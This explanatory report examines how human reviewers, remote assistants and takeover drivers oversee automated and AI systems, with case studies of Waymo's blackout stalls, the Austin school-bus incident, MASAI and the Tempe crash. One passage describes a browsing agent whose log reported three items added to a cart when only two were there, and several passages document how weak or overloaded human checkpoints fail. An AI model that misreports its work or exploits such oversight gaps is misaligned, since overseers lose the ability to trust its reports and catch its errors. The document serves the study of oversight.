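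Staffing for the average load is reasonable when requests are independent of one another, because a large team absorbs random peaks well. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely around one minute, standard queueing theory puts the average wait at about 17 seconds for a team of 20 reviewers who are busy 90% of the time, and at nine minutes for a single reviewer who is equally busy. A large team loses this advantage when one event causes many requests at once. For example, if a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, every copy of an agent can request review on the same morning, which is a common-cause failure of the reviewing system.

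Reviewers can also hide an overload by hurrying. At 40 seconds per request, the 20 people could answer all 1,800 and the manager would see no queue, but the reviewers would probably catch fewer errors. It would be better to answer the requests with the highest expected saving per minute first, and to slow the agents down until the reviewers catch up.

Designers also have to decide what happens to a request that nobody answers in time. If the action goes ahead, reviewers have only a limited time to veto it, and they are least able to do so when their workload is heavy. If the system cancels the action, a payment is only delayed, but a robotaxi that stops in a junction to wait for an answer is not in a safe state.

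### How many alarms an operator can handle

Process plants have dealt with this problem for decades, because their control rooms can produce far more alarms than anyone can read. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there in 1994. Under HSE's principles, every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out.

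IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, collects the usual limits from industry standards.

| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, in steady operation | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
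| Share of time in an alarm flood (more than 10 in ten minutes) | under 1% | over 2.5% |

The target of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the situation, act and see the plant respond. According to the guidance, if the average rate is much higher, operators stop believing the alarms and habitually ignore them. This had happened at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. The control room got 300 to 400 alarms a day and 8,500 during one incident, or 12 a minute, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*.

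The 20 reviewers who answer one request a minute each handle ten in ten minutes, the most a plant operator should face in the worst ten minutes of an upset. The comparison is rough, since approving a payment takes less thought than diagnosing a fault in a refinery. But if each request needs investigation, the plant target of six an hour per person is more realistic, and 1,800 requests an hour would take 300 people.

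Reducing the number of requests is usually better than hiring 300 people to review them. Plants usually start by fixing or removing what engineers call bad actors, the few alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. An operator of AI agents could similarly start by listing the requests that reviewers almost always approve. If the action is harmless or reversible, the operator can replace the request with a fixed permission. For dangerous actions, a very high approval rate is a reason to test whether reviewers are reading the requests.

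### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first request confirmation through remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice while the car continues to drive itself. The cars were designed to wait for a response, and responses were delayed during the blackout.

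Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, as well as stops at dark signals. The vehicles drove on after more than 96% of the stops. City officials said people had to move more than 60 vehicles manually, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

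| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's first record of dark signals |
| 2:30 p.m. | First public complaint about a stalled Waymo |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual level |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |

Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable trouble during the first hours and handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals correctly. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo blames the delays on a spike in requests caused by a confirmation rule it had adopted out of caution when its service was much smaller.

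Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, gave a different account of the afternoon. She testified that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reports. The 2:30 p.m. complaint in Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* supports this, though it concerns one stalled car and doesn't show a fleet-wide failure. Carroll's staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. At the same hearing, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had also delayed the hotline, according to SFCTA, the city's transport authority. The hotline was the fallback for a stalled car, and it failed for the same reason as the remote assistance.

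Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, suspected that Waymo had handled the queue of requests from its cars poorly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff would have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car's request separately could make the delays spiral. Waymo also had defenders, including William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

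Both accounts can be right. Most crossings went well, since the 1,593 long stops would amount to less than a quarter of them even if all had been at dark signals. But a few stationary cars at a junction can hold up everyone behind them, including fire engines. The critics have the stronger case on timing, because a citywide blackout is a foreseeable cause of simultaneous requests and Waymo knew of dark signals about six hours before it suspended service.

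The staffing figures show how little margin there was. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. They respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. At that ratio, if a request takes a minute, the assistants can keep up only while the average car asks less than once every 43 minutes. More generally, R assistants who take t minutes per request can answer at most

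R × W / t

simultaneous requests within W minutes. Suppose all 70 had been free to help San Francisco, at a minute per request. They could have answered 140 cars within two minutes, or about one in six of the 829. An operator can turn this sum into a rule for suspending service, by comparing it with the number of cars that would ask at once in a blackout. Raising the number of assistants enough to cover every such event would cost a great deal, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

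Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The second change is good checkpoint design. Waymo's staff knew the power was out across the district, which an individual car could not detect, and they can now pass that information to every car with one decision instead of confirming it junction by junction. The alert should also help Waymo suspend service sooner, provided someone has authority to act on it.

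With fewer requests, the cars must handle more by themselves. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that proceeds without asking has to understand their signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The remedy was a software update (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The recall does not prove that Waymo was wrong to relax its confirmation rule, but a car is most likely to meet an officer directing traffic at a junction during a blackout.

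## How well people catch an AI system's errors

A human checkpoint stops a wrong payment only if the reviewer notices the error. The earlier payment examples assumed that reviewers catch 60% of errors, but the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Reliability engineers treat a reviewer as a component with a failure rate that they expect to change with working conditions, as a valve's does with heat or dirt.

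### Human error probability

A human error probability is the number of errors people make at a task divided by their opportunities to make them. If clerks overlook 30 of 1,000 changed account numbers, the probability is 3%. Nuclear engineers developed the best-known methods for estimating it, because the risk of a reactor accident depends partly on what operators do after an alarm, and such alarms are too rare for anyone to measure it by counting errors.

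THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, was set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst splits a job into steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, looks up a basic error probability for each, adjusts it for the conditions and combines the results. SPAR-H, a quicker method that the same regulator published in 2005, has only two basic error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is wrong) and 0.001 for action. The analyst then multiplies these by factors for eight conditions, including the time available, stress, complexity and training.

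Take a reviewer who must work out whether a payment is fraudulent, has barely enough time (a factor of 10) and is under high stress (a factor of 2). The error probability is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2, or one in five. With three or more bad conditions the product can exceed 1, so SPAR-H corrects it:

P = NF / (N(F − 1) + 1)

N is the starting value and F is the product of the factors. When a person has barely enough time (10), is under extreme stress (5) and faces a highly complex case (5), F is 250 and the probability of error is 0.72.

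Both methods also allow for dependence, the tendency of one error to make the next more likely. If two people check the same payment and the first makes an error, THERP raises the second's error probability above what it would be for that person alone. The increase is larger when the two judgements are more closely linked, for example because the same team makes them minutes apart from the same information.

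| Dependence | Chance that the second person errs too | Both err, if N is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 in 100 |

An AI model that has already judged the payment can take the place of the first person. The formulas apply to AI better than the starting values do. A reactor operator has long training, a written procedure and an alarm, while a reviewer of AI output usually sees nothing on the screen to suggest an error. Measured miss rates for such reviewers are far above one in 100, so a designer should measure them instead of using the nuclear figures.

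### The case for pairing a person with an AI

If a person and an AI both look for hazards, a hazard gets through only when both miss it. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses this argument against a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers had judged current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the researcher is tired and spots only half, the AI cuts the share missed from 50% to 15%. Radpour adds that a model does not get tired or grow used to a danger, so it should miss different hazards than a person does.

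That is a fair reply to anyone who would reject an assistant merely for being 70% accurate. But multiplying the two miss rates takes several things for granted:

- The person and the AI do not find the same hazards difficult.
- The person looks as carefully with the AI as without it.
- The person can see a hazard that the AI has not reported.
- A warning from either one is enough to stop the action.

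Radpour accepts that the gain depends on people acting on the warnings, and considers uncritical deference to wrong answers the most dangerous case. A slightly longer formula makes room for both problems:

P(miss) = am + (1 − a)w

Here a is the share of hazards that the AI misses, m is the share of those hazards that the person also misses, and w is the share of the AI's correct warnings that the person dismisses. The 6% comes from a = 0.3, m = 0.2 and w = 0. If m rises above two-thirds, the pair misses more than the person would alone.

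### What people do when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had automation and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Their explanation was that people with several tasks tend to shift their attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling.

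*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment on each kind of error. In the experiment on commission errors, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

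In a test of omission errors, ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without an AI's marks. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median miss rate was 29% unaided and 61% with the AI. THERP's formula for high dependence would predict (1 + 0.29)/2, or about 65%, which is surprisingly close for a method designed around control panels.

In Radpour's example, the AI provides little benefit if the person misses 61% of the hazards that it misses. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.61 = 18% of hazards, compared with 20% for the person alone. If the person also dismisses one correct warning in 20, they miss 22%, slightly more than the person would miss without the AI. The 61% comes from ten people and a test set that the researchers had filled with AI errors, so it is only a rough guide to ordinary work. Still, it contradicts the premise that people look just as carefully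 when they have help.

### When errors are rare

People also find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. Screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them without signs of cancer, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out. A person who approves an AI agent's payments may have even less to find. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer who sees 500 a day will come across an error about once a month.

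Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed that alertness can fade quickly. In their study, 36 people each completed six small programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in another third, and passed them but had a hidden defect in the rest. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

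Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They succeeded in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the finding is confirmed, one correct result is enough to make people less vigilant.

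As models improve and errors become rarer, reviewers could get worse at catching them, but the system can still improve overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's error rate drops from 1% to 0.1% and that its reviewers, who now see few errors, go from catching 60% of them to catching 20%. The rate of uncaught errors falls from 0.4% to 0.08%, a fivefold reduction. Anyone who assumed that the reviewers would still catch 60% would expect a tenfold reduction.

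### Reviewers who see only what the system shows

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. Most of the tasks ended with a wrong result. In one task, which involved comparing the prices of aquarium tickets, ten of 12 attempts ended that way. In another case, a participant asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

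A reviewer who relies on an agent's own account of its work is not an independent check on that agent. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes the model's attention and the operator's as two gates in series. If the model leaves a finding out of its report, the operator is unlikely to recover it.

A plausible account can also put reviewers at ease. When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, and 65% with a list that set the requirements of the task against what the agent had found. (The tasks differed between designs, so part of the gap may be chance.)

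The researchers then built a better display around that list and tested it on 12 more people. These participants took about 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%, but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the programming study, where participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks in which they had missed the defect.

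### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that a person and an AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is normal practice. In the other, an AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

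| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round, matter most here because they include those that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published these final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

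Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and presents this as fewer missed cancers. The difference could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. The trial aimed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and narrowly did so. The statistical evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger, but some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed anyone. The trial did not measure deaths or such overdiagnosis.

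The radiologists were still needed for the examinations that the AI rated low-risk. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the images of the other 13%, which the AI had rated less suspicious.

### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the two by 0.23. Combining them brought a gain of 0.46 over people alone when the people were stronger, and a loss of 0.54 relative to AI alone when the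 AI was stronger.

Most of those experiments predate generative AI. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two did better alone. Individual results vary widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

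The first two rows below come from one experimental design that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The third gives median scores from a trial that Sánchez describes, in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
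| Diagnosing written medical cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, and people always knew which of two conflicting answers to trust, people and the AI together would reach 95% accuracy on the birds and 88% on the hotel reviews. They came fairly close on the birds, which the people knew well. On the reviews, people were barely better than guessing and could not tell when to accept the AI's answer, so the combined result was worse than the AI's alone.

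### Why the results differ

MASAI and the pooled experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and the pooled experiments also show a gain on that comparison. MASAI had no group in which the AI read the images alone, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists with AI did better than the better of the two alone.

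The tasks also differ in how easily a person can check the AI. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may explain the contrast between screening and the GPT-4 trial, though nobody has tested it directly. It would also explain the results of the programming study, where participants had to think of an unusual input to expose a hidden defect.

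Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they caution that this is a correlation. In most of the pooled experiments, the person and the AI each answered the whole question and the person made the final decision. MASAI instead used the AI to decide when a second radiologist was needed.

Experiments include far more AI errors than occur in normal use. In the test with false suggestions, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the very experienced radiologists would average about 71% correct over the 40 images. Had 2% been wrong, the same behaviour would have given an average of nearly 82%, and the bias would have been barely noticeable. A trial under normal conditions measures whether the AI helps on average. Calculating the safety of a human checkpoint requires a test with many errors, which measures how much protection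 the person gives when the AI fails.

The pooled experiments may also understate how useful checkpoints are. A person who makes the final decision can lower accuracy by replacing a right answer with a wrong one, but a reviewer who can only hold a payment can at worst delay a correct one. Such a reviewer can be less accurate than the AI overall and still be useful, as long as they catch some errors the AI would have let through.

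### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required drivers in both directions to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next.

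1. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The robotaxi asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The robotaxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

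Nobody was hurt. The robotaxi had done the right thing until a person gave it wrong information, so a human checkpoint meant to catch errors introduced one.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles, examines whether a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated picture. The average delays they disclosed ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Some worst-case delays were longer, such as May Mobility's 500 milliseconds. A delay of this size is unlikely to explain the Austin assistant's wrong answer, because the assistant was in Michigan and the car was standing still. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the wrong answer.

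All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. In a letter that Markey published with Interiano's, Waymo says that its cars can reject an unsafe path and describes one that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist.

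Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance. The case at least shows that the assurance covers little, because the companies' safeguard works against bad advice about things the car has already established. The car requests help mainly when it hasn't established the answer. It can reject a path through a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. To reject the "No" in Austin, it would have had to establish that the bus's signals were active, which is what it had requested help with.

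The way the system combined the two judgements seems to have been the weak point. Radpour's multiplication requires that a warning from either party be enough to stop the action. In Austin the car's caution was not enough, because one wrong word from the assistant cancelled it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is 90% sure that a bus's signals are active and that an assistant answers such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

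0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

A car that weighed the answer against its own evidence would keep waiting or ask another assistant. A second "No" from an assistant who had not seen the first would lower the figure to 0.4%, if the two assistants' errors were independent. However, some robotaxis would then wait too long behind buses whose signals are off. Waymo has not published how sure the car was.

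These conclusions are provisional because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years. The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. The Austin incident was one of many. Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses, but Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the update, which led regulators to open a new inquiry in November. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. Nothing published so far shows how many of these cases involved a remote assistant.

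### Making reviewers better

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer keeps their judgement independent of it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduced over-reliance on AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This found more cancers than conventional reading, but it saves no work at the first reading. A company could reserve the method for its riskiest payments. The method would not have been enough in Austin, where the assistant apparently answered without a suggestion from the car.

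Reviewers have a chance to notice what the agent left out if they see the raw evidence, such as the shop's own checkout page for an order or the original documents for an insurance claim. But showing them everything does not work, because participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found the full record of the agent's steps exhausting to read. They valued a list of the agent's assumptions and of what it had looked for but not found, with links to the sources. The improved display raised confidence more than accuracy, so a company that introduces one should test whether reviewers catch known errors with it rather than ask them whether they like it.

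Reviewers also need time. In the programming study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Fixing the code accounts for part of the difference, but rewarding reviewers for speed probably leads them to miss more errors. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time.

Rotation and breaks address tiredness. Shifts at the robotaxi and truck companies vary, from 12 hours with breaks at Aurora to about seven and a half hours of active work at Tesla. Rotation doesn't seem to have been tested on people who review AI output, and the gain would probably be limited. Replacing reviewers before they tire would not be enough, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Training has limits too. In a trial Sánchez describes,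 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given deliberately flawed advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice.

A more promising idea is to plant known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. This, too, seems not to have been tested directly on reviewers of AI output. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Alertness fell rapidly after a single correct task, which suggests that planted errors have to be frequent.

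In an invented example, a reviewer checks 500 payments a day, of which one in 1,000 is wrong. Planting ten errors a day would raise the share of wrong payments from 0.1% to about 2% and add 2% to the reviewer's work. If the reviewer caught 120 of the 200 errors planted over 20 working days, the company could estimate the detection rate for errors of that kind at 60%, give or take seven percentage points, instead of guessing. The bank connection must refuse the planted payments, because the reviewer would approve the 80 they missed.

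## Taking over and stopping: people as the last resort

In a takeover, a person assumes active control while the system is running. The car or aircraft is already moving, so the person must act before it does harm, and if nobody takes over from a failing autopilot, the failure continues. A reviewer who approves payments can take an extra minute, because a payment waits until someone approves it.

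### Bainbridge's argument

Many designs rely on a person to take over when the automation can't handle a situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over. The paper is mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft. Its argument has five premises.

1. Automation leaves people the hardest cases. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, and the operator gets whatever remains, including abnormal situations.
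2. It takes away their practice. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched the automation for a long time may be inexperienced again. Such an operator tends to overcorrect, and then cannot easily tell whether the plant is misbehaving because of the fault or because of the corrections. Rarely used knowledge is also harder to recall.
3. It takes away their sense of what the system is doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. A person who must take over suddenly has to act without it.
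4. It asks them to watch for rare events. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.
5. It asks them to check decisions that they cannot check. The computer has the job because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can.

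People usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual and less to do, but automation tends to leave them less skilled and busier. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

The same problem arises with software. A clerk who takes over a half-finished order from an AI agent doesn't know what the agent has already promised the customer, and must read the log or guess.

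Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly the harm develops and how easily the process can be stopped. Bainbridge did not conclude that people are useless in emergencies.

| Situation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| Harm develops within seconds | Respond automatically. If no reliable automatic response exists and a failure would be unacceptable, do not build the system |
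| Harm develops somewhat more slowly | Drill operators in responses that buy time, with frequent practice on a realistic simulator |
| The process can safely run on for several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and shut down by hand |

### The time budget

A takeover succeeds only if all its stages fit into the time available:

detection + understanding + decision + action + system response < time until harm

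For a driver, these stages are seeing the pedestrian, realising that the car will not stop, choosing to brake, pressing the pedal and waiting for the car to slow down. If the driver uses all the available time working out what is wrong, a faster pedal will not help.

Researchers have measured the human part of this budget in many driving experiments, mostly as the time between a car's request and the driver's first response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no device in their hands and no visual task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Age made no consistent difference. A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis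 of take over time from automated driving*, associates takeover alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times and head-up displays with 14.8% shorter times.

These averages probably understate how long real drivers take, because a participant in an experiment may face several takeovers in an hour, while the owner of a good automated car may face one a year. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the pooled study's averages hide individuals who were much slower. Those slower drivers are the ones who crash. Martens and Zhang also caution that the study measured time and not quality. Speed is a poor measure of success, since drivers who have more time tend to take longer but take over better.

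The pooled study also found that the spread of takeover times grows with the average. As an invented example, suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times. About 4% will miss a six-second limit. If a distracting task raises the average by a third, to 4 seconds, and the spread grows in proportion, about 14% will miss the limit, about three times as many.

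### Driving-automation levels

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels by how the car and the person divide the work, not by how safe the car is.

| Level | What the automation does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and step in without being asked |
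| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions and can reach a safe state alone | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives by itself anywhere | Nothing |

Level 2 automation requires drivers to watch the road constantly, which people do badly. Level 3 lets them look away, but they then need time to understand the situation when the car asks them to take over. The car also has to detect early enough that it needs help. This is fairly easy at the end of a mapped motorway, but a car that has mistaken a pedestrian for something harmless won't detect that it needs help. At Level 4, the safety case can't rely on a driver taking over, so the fallback path has to work without anyone in the driver's seat.

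### Tempe: 1.9 seconds to brake

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car relied on the operator in the driver's seat to prevent crashes, much as a Level 2 car relies on its driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

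| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a video |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignores her earlier positions after each change |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her 243 feet ahead |
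| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, and that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have prevented the crash. The 1.9-second limit is probably cautious, because a car covers less ground each second as it brakes. Working from distance instead of time gives about 2.6 seconds. Someone watching the road with a foot above the brake, as Uber's rules required, could brake within either limit.

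An operator who was waiting for an alert could not feasibly have taken over in time. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from the pedestrian and needed about 68 feet to stop, even with the hardest braking the road allowed. Uber had added a one-second pause before braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take control, but the car did not signal that the pause had begun.

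After the pause, the software would brake hard only if braking could prevent the collision entirely. Braking immediately at the software's limit of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, assuming the brakes took full effect at once.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. But long uneventful drives make inattention predictable, and Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and about five months before the crash it had gone from two operators per car to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the operator.

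Uber later restored the second operator and the Volvo's braking, phased out the pause and limited each operator's time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera that raises an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. That should discourage phone use, but the operator in Tempe had less time than that to react, so an alert could still come too late for the operator to take over.

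### Air France 447: the warning that nobody used

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had more time, but they never understood what was wrong. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls dropped to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude.

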